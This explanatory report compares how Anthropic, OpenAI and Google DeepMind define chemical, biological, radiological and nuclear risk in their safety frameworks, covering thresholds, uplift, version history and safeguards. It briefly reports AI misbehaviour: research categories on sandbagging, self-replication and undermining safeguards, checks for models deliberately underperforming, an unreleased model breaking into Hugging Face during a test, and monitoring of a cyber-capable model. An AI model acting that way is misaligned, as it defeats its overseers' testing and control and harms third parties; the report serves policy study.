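# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in their safety frameworks

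## What the category covers and how safety frameworks use it

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill or injure through poison, disease, radiation or a nuclear explosion. The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, treat help with making such weapons as one of the gravest misuses of their products. A model that can explain a reaction or find what went wrong in a failed laboratory procedure is useful to students and vaccine developers, and possibly to terrorists. The companies' main response is the safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards.

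Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) define the weapons category differently in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind began in 2024 with biology alone and widened the category in February 2025 to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI began with all four and in April 2025 narrowed the part it formally tracks to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's policy covered all four until a rewrite in 2026 left only chemical and biological weapons. These differences matter because each company attaches tests and duties to the risks inside its category and handles the rest more loosely.

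### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon injures with a toxic substance, such as a nerve agent or mustard gas. A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin that an organism produces. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei and destroys by blast, heat and radiation.

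The materials for a nuclear weapon are the hardest to get. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and specialised equipment among the physical barriers to building one. Radioactive sources are more common because hospitals and industry use them, though under licence. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) singled out biological and chemical weapons because it judged their material requirements to be "not as onerous".

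Nuclear weapons also differ from the rest in how much about them is secret. The basics of their design are public, but building a working weapon takes extensive classified know-how, and OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. By contrast, much of the relevant biology is openly published because medicine relies on the same knowledge. Would-be biological attackers tend to lack understanding and practical skill. Google DeepMind (2024) judged that many harmful biological threats were out of reach for non-experts because they lacked the knowledge, and warned that a language model able to fill the gaps could make society considerably more vulnerable to attacks by amateurs.

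The four types of weapon also differ in how much harm they can do and how that harm spreads. A nuclear explosion can destroy a city in one event. A chemical release mostly harms the people it reaches directly. Radiological weapons contaminate an area at great cost but would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear blast, and OpenAI rates nuclear risks as substantially more severe than radiological ones. Only a contagious pathogen keeps spreading from person to person after its release. OpenAI estimates that millions of people could die from a new biological agent with high mortality and easy transmission, comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list of dangerous agents. It also rates biological threats as potentially more severe than chemical ones. That ranking is less clear for toxins and non-contagious organisms, which count as biological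 weapons but, like poisons, don't spread from person to person.

The grouping is much older than the AI companies. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. Cold War armed forces trained for "ABC" and later "NBC" defence because soldiers needed much the same protective clothing, detectors and decontamination drill against all of them. Civil-defence and emergency planners adopted the term "CBRN", which lists radiological weapons separately, as worry about terrorism grew in the 1990s and after 2001. The weapons were grouped largely because they required similar defences. AI companies need to assess how much a model helps an attacker, and the same four weapons may not belong together on that basis.

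### From threat model to safeguards

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Capability thresholds come first in its list of the components these policies share. The companies use different terms, but the sequence of steps is similar.

Defining the category starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it, and where a model could help them. Anthropic (2024) broke this down into actors, attack pathways, the bottlenecks where a model's capability would matter, and types of harm. Only very large harms qualify. OpenAI sets the minimum at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same figures in the first version of its policy.

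The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a formal risk assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains this step most plainly. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to contribute along them. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. High means a significant increase in existing risks, such as a model that helps people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means a qualitatively new kind of threat, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

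To judge whether a model has reached the threshold, the company measures proxies, since it cannot let anyone build a weapon as a test. OpenAI runs automated tests with a warning score set in advance. It may add what it calls deep dives, which can be attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, assessments by outside evaluators, or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined adversary may find a way around refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, since later tools and techniques may get more out of the same model.

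A model could also cross a threshold between rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the real one to get warning before that happens. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to act as though a model had passed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. None of the three companies decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by test scores alone. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

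A model that reaches a threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, through refusal training, monitoring of use and checks on who has access. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them may be able to remove the refusals. Under Anthropic's 2024 framework, a model that reached the CBRN weapons threshold needed both kinds at a level Anthropic named AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. Version 2 of its framework did not yet specify which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had done so.

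### Inside and outside the category

The effect of including a risk is clearest in OpenAI's framework, which separates Tracked Categories from Research Categories. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI measures capability at each covered deployment, which includes every frontier model it plans to release, and prepares safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Its duties for a Research Category are lighter. It develops the threat model further, works on ways to measure the capability, and publishes summaries of its findings where feasible. Nuclear and radiological weapons have been a Research Category since April 2025, and the framework sets no High or Critical level for them. It mentions heightened safeguards, in consultation with the US government, as a possible response. OpenAI also builds its models to withhold help with high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests how well they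 do so. These measures provide some protection, but OpenAI has not committed in advance to a specific response if a model shows a specific level of nuclear or radiological capability.

The other two companies have taken similar intermediate positions, testing for a risk without committing in their frameworks to any particular response to the results. In 2024 Anthropic kept cyberattack capabilities on a watch list. It tested for them and consulted experts, but set no threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should be. Google DeepMind was already running evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities in May 2024, when the weapons part of its framework covered only biology.

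Google DeepMind's rules say the company can still release a model that has reached a CBRN threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its considerations include what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without similar protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

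Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to a serious harm. That reasoning holds only if the thresholds cover the harms that matter. If they leave out a type of weapon, no result in that area can change whether the model counts as an acceptable risk, although the company's ordinary safety practices still apply.

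### Uplift and its arithmetic

Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much having the model increases an actor's chance of success or the expected harm. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, the tools the actor is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses a world without generative AI.

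Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the success rate with it. Uplift can then take two forms:

- as a difference, p₁ − p₀
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

Suppose 5% of people who attempt a difficult task succeed with ordinary resources, and 10% succeed when they also have the model. The difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2, and these two correct figures leave quite different impressions.

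Neither the ratio nor the difference is enough alone. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but it adds one success per thousand attempts, while the first example adds fifty. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 5 points, as the first example does, but the ratio is only 1.1. If nobody succeeds without the model, as may happen when beginners attempt something very hard, p₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The claim that a model "doubles" a risk therefore means little without the starting rate.

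Expected harm also depends on the number of attempts and the damage each success does. If a model raises the success rate of twenty groups from 5% to 10%, the expected number of successes rises from one to two. But a capable model might also persuade people to try who would otherwise have given up. If thirty groups try at the 10% rate, the expected number is three, so the model has added two successes, whereas the higher success rate alone would have added one. Google DeepMind words its CBRN level in terms of additional expected harm at severe scale, which can include the number of attempts as well as their quality. OpenAI's High level depends on "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the person could have had anyway, but the associated risk in its threat model is a greater likelihood and frequency of attacks.

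The CBRN thresholds leave it to judgement how much uplift is too much. OpenAI in 2025 required "meaningful" assistance, Anthropic in 2024 wrote of "significantly" helping, and Google DeepMind's 2026 text uses "severe scale" without giving a figure. OpenAI's 2023 framework did illustrate one of its cybersecurity levels with a number, a saving of more than twofold in an operator's time, but it gave no equivalent for weapons. Two companies could therefore disagree about the same 5-point rise without either misreading its own policy.

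### The versions and what they cover

The three companies have revised their frameworks so often that a statement about any one of them needs a date. Anthropic (2023) announced the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and gave the creation of bioweapons by terrorists or states as an example of deliberate misuse. The 2024 version covered all four weapon types with a single threshold. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added a second CBRN threshold in March 2025, and a small revision that May, which the table below omits, changed only a footnote about insider threats. Anthropic's note on its May 2026 version refers to a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

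Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as ones it might add later, and version 2.0 added them (Google DeepMind, 2025).

| Company | Date | Version | Weapon types |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Beta | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 2 | Biological and chemical (tracked); nuclear and radiological (research only) |
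| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 1.0 | Biological |
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | 2.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Biological (an example in the announcement) |
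| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Anthropic | 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Anthropic | 24 February to 8 July 2026 | 3.0 to 3.4 | Chemical, biological |

Google DeepMind widened its category on 4 February 2025. On 31 March, Anthropic added its second threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and kept all four weapon types in it. OpenAI narrowed its category on 15 April. The weapons themselves had not changed in those ten weeks, so the explanation must lie in how each company decides what a framework is for.

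The table covers only the companies' main safety policies. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, still lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together in one category.

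## Google DeepMind puts all four under one threshold

Google DeepMind's framework has a single threshold for severe harm from all four kinds of weapon. The current wording is in version 3.1, from April 2026. At the end of July, Google DeepMind's version list listed no version later than 3.1. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported a higher security level and new "tracked" tiers, but both match the April changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still assesses CBRN risk against the two kinds of level in version 3.1.

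### From biosecurity to CBRN

Version 1.0, from May 2024, had a domain called Biosecurity with two Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), one for amateurs developing known threats and one for experts developing novel ones. Google DeepMind justified the expert level by arguing that very few biological agents can do exceptional harm, so discovering more of them, or ways to enhance them, could make a very severe attack or accident more likely. The framework described several grades of security and deployment measures but left matching them to the CCLs for later.

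In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw some sense in starting with biology. He wrote that biological risk seemed much scarier than chemical, radiological or nuclear risk because of how the harm scales and how easily a model could probably help. He thought developers would still have to check the others, at lower priority.

Version 2.0 replaced the two biological levels with one level for all four weapon types. A model reached this level if it could significantly help a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google DeepMind also recommended a security level for models that reached it. Version 2.0 dropped the level for experts developing novel agents, so the domain covered more weapons but fewer kinds of attacker. Biology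 still seems to have been the main concern, because the definition's only example was a self-replicating agent, and only biological agents replicate.

Google DeepMind gave no reason for widening the domain from biology to CBRN. Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three key changes: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to models that deliberately undermine human control. It doesn't mention the move to CBRN. Version 2.0 has a footnote explaining why the company dropped another domain, Autonomy, but no such note about Biosecurity. The company was already testing for the other three weapon types when it published version 1.0, which would have made the change easier but doesn't explain why the company thought it worth making.

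In September 2025, version 3.0 redefined the threshold in terms of harm and dropped the references to scientific protocols and a mass casualty event. A model now reaches the CCL if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 kept the new wording but doesn't list the reference scenarios, which determine how much each weapon type counts. With the same published definition, a set made up mostly of biological attacks would produce a different test from an even mix of the four types.

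### How the threshold works in version 3.1

Google DeepMind does a full capability assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It does a lighter check on later versions, typically after each round of post-training (refinement after the main training). A version needs a new full assessment if its added capabilities undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

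Google DeepMind's main tests are early-warning evaluations based on the scenarios from its threat modelling. Evaluators try to give the model suitable tools, extra computing power while it works, and other aids, in order to measure what people could do with systems built around the model. This may be considerably more than the model can do alone.

The alert threshold is set slightly before the CCL and can draw on expert judgement as well as test results. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with internal and outside experts as needed, and prepares a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. But if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan can instead be to adjust the alert threshold, which is reasonable if the alert came too early. An alert therefore commits the company to further analysis and a plan,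 but not to any particular safeguard. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 named a halt to development as a possible response, but version 3.1 does not.

If the company concludes that the model has reached the CCL itself, it must assess the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) and support that assessment with a safety case. A safety case is a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. For CBRN, the argument might rest on how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), how widely the company plans to release it, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The "appropriate governance function" has to accept the case before an external release, but not before internal use. Version 2.0 gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that approve response plans, but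 version 3.1 names none.

For this CCL, Google DeepMind also recommends securing the model's weights to Security Level 2+. The level builds on the second of five published by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The additions may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, reviews of training data for signs of tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. Version 3.0 had recommended Level 2.

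Google DeepMind argues for strong security because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so the theft, leak or unauthorised modification of a model at this level could be highly damaging. It also sees a reason to limit that security, since the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a substantial threat to its weights. The company compares these actors with the groups RAND calls OC3, a class that covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

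This rationale is almost word for word the one Google DeepMind had given for Level 2, so it can't explain why the level went up. The change log gives only the aim, which is to protect against non-state actors and insider threats. The rationale also focuses on whether the people who would carry out an attack could steal the weights themselves. They might not need to, because a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and much weaker groups could then use the model. That danger justifies the extra measures in Level 2+ better than the published reasoning does.

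Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It recommends the same Level 2+ for its cyberattack and harmful manipulation thresholds, and reserves Levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research.

### A lower level for smaller attacks

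Version 3.1 also added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN. A model reaches this level if it gives the same low to medium resourced actors enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. According to the independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was the only version of the framework to appear without a press release. The company instead added a short note to its September 2025 announcement, where Flynn and colleagues now describe TCLs as a way to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

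| | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Early-warning evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold | Yes | No |
| Needed before external release | Acceptable residual risk, supported by a safety case | Acceptable residual risk |
| Recommended security | Level 2+ | No level given |

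Under version 3.0, a model that could help only with smaller attacks reached no threshold, so its severe risk counted as acceptable. The company must now develop safeguards for such a model, assess the remaining risk and approve the result before releasing it. These duties are lighter than those at the CCL.

Google DeepMind doesn't say which weapons the TCL is meant to cover, or where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Smaller chemical and radiological attacks seem the most obvious candidates, since their damage is usually more contained than that of an epidemic or a nuclear explosion. This is an inference from the wording, and an attack with a toxin or a non-contagious organism might fit too. If the inference is right, the TCL partly substitutes for a separate chemical or radiological threshold without ranking the weapons by name.

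### What one category gains and what it costs

The best argument for a single category is that the threshold measures harm, so the company should act if a model adds severe expected harm, whether through a virus or a nerve agent. It doesn't have to rank the weapons in advance or rewrite the framework if progress in one field changes the ranking. A weapon that is a low priority today still counts in proportion to the harm a model adds through it.

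A model could also exceed a combined threshold while staying under four separate ones. Google DeepMind publishes no figures for this, but suppose it treated 100 units of additional expected harm as severe, and a model added 40 units through biological attacks, 30 through chemical attacks, and 20 each through radiological and nuclear attacks. The total of 110 would exceed a combined threshold of 100, but none of the four amounts would exceed a separate threshold of 100. It is unclear whether the real framework has this advantage, because Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it adds harm across its reference scenarios or judges each one alone. If it judges each one alone, the single threshold works like four thresholds with identical wording.

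Many safeguards can also work against all four kinds of misuse, including account bans, user verification, jailbreak detection and bug bounties. Weight security can't be divided by weapon, because someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities. Separate categories would need separate assessments but would often lead to the same protections.

A single category also avoids disputes over which threshold applies. A company with separate chemical and biological thresholds has to decide which one covers toxins, and careless definitions could leave some toxins out. An attack on a nuclear power station might release radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it could be classed as either nuclear or radiological. Google DeepMind's single domain covers both toxins and attacks of this kind.

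The main drawback of a single threshold is lost information. If Google DeepMind announces that a model has reached the CBRN threshold, a government can't tell from the announcement alone whether to worry about its hospitals' readiness for an epidemic or its controls on industrial chemicals. A finding that the model is below the threshold is just as uninformative, because the model could be close to it in biology and far from it in the other three areas. The security rationale has the same weakness, because it relies on the difficulty of defending against "certain CBRN threats" without identifying them.

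The lack of separate levels is a different problem, and it is clearest for nuclear weapons. The CCL and the TCL both concern low to medium resourced actors, who would struggle to get fissile material even with good instructions. A model could therefore provide detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons and still add little expected harm under this definition. The people best placed to use that knowledge would be in a state programme, but neither level covers uplift to well-resourced programmes. Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons in its category, but it's hard to see what nuclear capability alone would trigger its threshold, whereas a separate nuclear level could apply to a different actor.

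Google's published evaluations support parts of both arguments. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the domain as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "information risks". The four risks have that much in common, since information is the main thing a chatbot can contribute to any of these weapons. But the similarity is limited, because information is a larger share of what a would-be biological attacker lacks than of what a would-be nuclear attacker lacks.

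The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon follows the structure of the framework. Google covers CBRN in one section, which includes threat modelling, an assessment against the CCL, a much shorter one against the TCL, independent external testing, and a check on whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. The section reaches one conclusion for the whole domain. A single process can evidently cover all four weapon types, which supports the argument for bundling them. But any differences between the weapons still have to be combined into that one conclusion, because the framework has no separate threshold for each type.

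A longer report doesn't necessarily solve this. The Argon report has 217 pages, and Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what its scores and results meant. He was writing about the report in general, not the CBRN section, but his complaint suggests that readers of a combined category need a short statement of how each weapon type contributed to the verdict. Google DeepMind could publish a statement too general to help an attacker without changing its threshold. That would fix the loss of information, but a nuclear finding would still need a threshold it could realistically reach.

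## OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk and researches nuclear and radiological risk

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, separated biological and chemical risk from nuclear and radiological risk. Google DeepMind keeps all four in one category. OpenAI has since announced a rewrite, but version 2 still seems to be in force.

The announcement came in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI came to that view because it had found that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Neither event involved weapons, so they are weak evidence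 of what OpenAI will do about nuclear and radiological risk.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by 1 December 2026, and it kept using the old categories through the autumn. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September post designating Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity, links to the April 2025 announcement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November safety report on two newer models, which rates both as High for "Biological and Chemical capabilities". The rating is better evidence than the link because OpenAI could hardly have made it without a working definition of the category. In May, when it introduced the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

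### One category with four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed CBRN as one of four areas of catastrophic risk, along with cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, survive and do AI research by itself). OpenAI graded a model's risk in each area as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the grades after safeguards determined what it could do with the model.

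| Level | What the model can do | If the risk stays at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | OpenAI may release the model |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known CBRN threat | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | OpenAI may develop the model further but not release it |
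| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the whole process through connected tools without human help | OpenAI may do neither, apart from work that makes the model safer |

OpenAI planned to test each model first without safeguards, using versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question to find the worst case, and then again with safeguards on. A model rated Critical in the worst case and High with safeguards could stay in development but not be released to the public. A worst-case rating of High was enough to require tighter security against theft.

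Helping with any one of the four types of weapon could raise a model's risk level. If a model had enabled someone who had taken an introductory course to create a radiological threat, it would have reached High even if it gave no help with biological threats, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

OpenAI grouped the four weapons for practical reasons, not because it thought them alike. It said that grouping some risks brought "operational efficiencies" and kept the list short. Its three reasons for having separate categories would also have supported separating nuclear weapons from biological ones: abilities in different fields may improve at different speeds, specialists can design better tests for their own field, and safeguards can then be narrower and less disruptive. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative, and in its reasons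 for the High level it was already more worried about biological and chemical weapons than about the other two. The later split was therefore more consistent with the 2023 reasoning than the change in categories suggests.

The beta also included a sample scorecard, with placeholders for figures, to show how OpenAI might report its results. For CBRN, it described hypothetical studies comparing people who had a search engine and the model with people who had only the search engine. One group of participants had doctorates in biology, and another was made up of undergraduates who had taken some biology courses. OpenAI added that the same result held for people trained in chemistry and in the nuclear and radiological fields. The examples suggest that in 2023 OpenAI had much the same kind of study in mind for all four types of weapon. Sixteen months later, it had concluded that it could not fully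 study one of the four this way.

### Five criteria for tracking

Version 2 replaced the appeal to efficiency with a test. OpenAI now treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
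- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to harm above the framework's minimum.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The comparison includes its scale, its cost and the kind of actor involved.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

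OpenAI based these criteria in part on a framework by Meta. A risk has to meet all of them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted, so a risk that meets only four gets no thresholds.

Measurability is an odd criterion to combine with plausibility, severity, novelty and irreversibility, because it describes the state of the tests rather than the danger. Under these rules, even a large, real danger falls outside the tracked part of the framework if nobody has a good way to measure how much a model adds to it.

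There is still a practical reason for the rule, which is that a threshold only binds a company if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI applied similar thinking elsewhere in version 2 when it dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical. It said the lower levels had played no part in how the work was done. A weak novel weapon no longer has its own threshold, though it counted as High in 2023 because it might be an early sign of something much worse.

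Risks that fail the test but could still lead to severe harm become Research Categories, of which there were five in April 2025. Four concern what a model might do by itself: act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform in evaluations (sandbagging), copy itself and acquire resources, or undermine the safeguards placed on it. The fifth, nuclear and radiological capability, is the only one in which the danger is a person using the model to get a weapon.

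### The reasons for the move

OpenAI explained the change in one paragraph of version 2. Besides the classified know-how and scarce materials, it cited legal controls on information and equipment, and concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Secrecy makes nuclear risk harder to evaluate because an evaluator can only score a model's answer by knowing what a correct answer looks like. For much of biology, a specialist can learn this from published research and laboratory experience. A nuclear specialist without a security clearance can check whether the model repeats public information but may not be able to tell whether it has gone beyond that, which is what matters. A specialist with a clearance could tell, but might be unable to publish the result or even share it with the company's ordinary staff. OpenAI alludes to this problem when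 it mentions the complexity of handling classified information.

The physical barriers make it less likely that a model's nuclear knowledge would lead to a weapon, which is a reason to think the risk is small for most actors. Unlike secrecy, they don't make that knowledge harder to test, so they aren't a reason to think the risk is unknown.

OpenAI's paragraph combines the two and doesn't identify which of the five criteria nuclear and radiological risk fails to meet. The company was more specific about other changes in the same revision. It began tracking AI self-improvement because that risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and it removed persuasion because the harms did not fit its definition of severe.

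OpenAI most likely researches nuclear risk rather than tracking it because the risk is hard to measure. It describes Research Categories as areas that either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or do no direct harm themselves, and nuclear weapons do direct harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, also describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations. Low severity is unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI intends to prioritize nuclear research over radiological research because the likely harm is so much greater. OpenAI may also doubt that the risk is plausible or net new because of the physical barriers, but it doesn't draw that conclusion.

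What would change the decision depends on OpenAI's reason for it. If the problem is measurement, better tests run by people with security clearances would solve it, and OpenAI could track nuclear capability again even if the danger hadn't changed. If OpenAI thinks there is no plausible path to harm, better tests would make no difference. It would need evidence that a model could help an actor overcome the barriers to obtaining materials, or that the actors most likely to use the model already had them.

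These reasons don't apply well to radiological weapons, which need neither fissile material nor a secret design. In the one sentence of its explanation about these weapons, OpenAI calls their risks "related but distinct" and says it expects its nuclear research to inform its work on them. A better argument may be that few radiological attacks would reach the company's minimum for severe harm. But OpenAI does not make this argument, and the cost of cleaning up a contaminated city could count against it.

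OpenAI published only its reasons for moving nuclear and radiological risk off the tracked list, but it may have a fuller explanation internally. The beta version of the framework required anyone proposing a change to give the Safety Advisory Group a summary of the evidence for and against it. If OpenAI followed that procedure in 2025, the summary included the evidence for keeping nuclear and radiological risk on the list.

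### What research status changes

Version 2 weakens the 2023 nuclear rules most at Critical, the top risk level. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not continue ordinary development of a model with Critical nuclear capability until safeguards had reduced the risk to High. Version 2 has no level of nuclear capability that would halt development in this way.

| | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
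|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | At each covered deployment | No fixed schedule |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Required before release at High, and during development at Critical | Possibly heightened, in consultation with the US government |
| Halt to development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No commitment |
| Publication | Test results and reasoning with major releases | Summaries of research where feasible |
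| Refusal of dangerous requests | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI commits to testing biological and chemical capability at each covered deployment, though it uses mainly biological tests for both. Covered deployments include launches of new models, internal-only use of AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, and changes to an existing model that make the earlier assessment out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune it. For nuclear and radiological capability, OpenAI promises to review the latest research periodically but doesn't say how often. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can recommend a change to the framework.

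The tests that continue measure how well OpenAI's models follow their refusal policies on high-risk questions about building weapons. Tests for a Tracked Category measure capability, using a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that refuses every nuclear question in a test gets the same refusal score whether it has a great deal of dangerous knowledge or none. Only the capability test measures how much of that knowledge the model could reveal if its refusals failed.

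Three months after the change, in July 2025, OpenAI applied the biological and chemical rules to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company decided to treat the launch as High in that domain and activated the safeguards for that level. By November 2026, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 report, OpenAI had begun to prepare for models that cross the threshold for the next level, Critical, in biology, and was therefore working on four representative scenarios for a more detailed analysis. OpenAI also does threat modelling for Research Categories, but no threshold determines when that work must be finished.

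The only example so far of what happens at Critical comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra after finding that the model might meet the threshold. Constantin reported that from 7 August 2026 OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, through a system that samples each piece of text the model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost. The threshold was not the only reason for caution, because the Hugging Face break-in was another. OpenAI later designated Astra as Critical and released it with stronger safeguards. The duty to halt is therefore closer to a duty to pause until the company is satisfied with its protections. Even so, a finding about Astra's cyber capability led to substantial steps that OpenAI had partly written down in advance, whereas an equivalent nuclear finding would start with a consultation.

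That consultation might still lead to strong measures. OpenAI mentions "further actions" beyond heightened safeguards, and the government may know things about the threat that the company can't. But OpenAI lists these measures as potential responses. It is more definite about at least one other Research Category. If a model becomes able to replicate itself and acquire resources, the listed response is to make that area a Tracked Category. OpenAI lists no similar response for nuclear and radiological capability, although it says in general terms that research areas may become tracked ones.

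OpenAI's description of the nuclear capability is surprisingly broad. It covers a model that could meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or that could enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without detection. The description isn't limited to novices or groups with few resources, so help to a state's secret weapons programme would seem to qualify. Google DeepMind's threshold leaves out well-resourced programmes of this kind, and a nuclear capability alone is unlikely to trigger it. OpenAI therefore describes a more realistic capability but makes a weaker commitment than Google DeepMind does.

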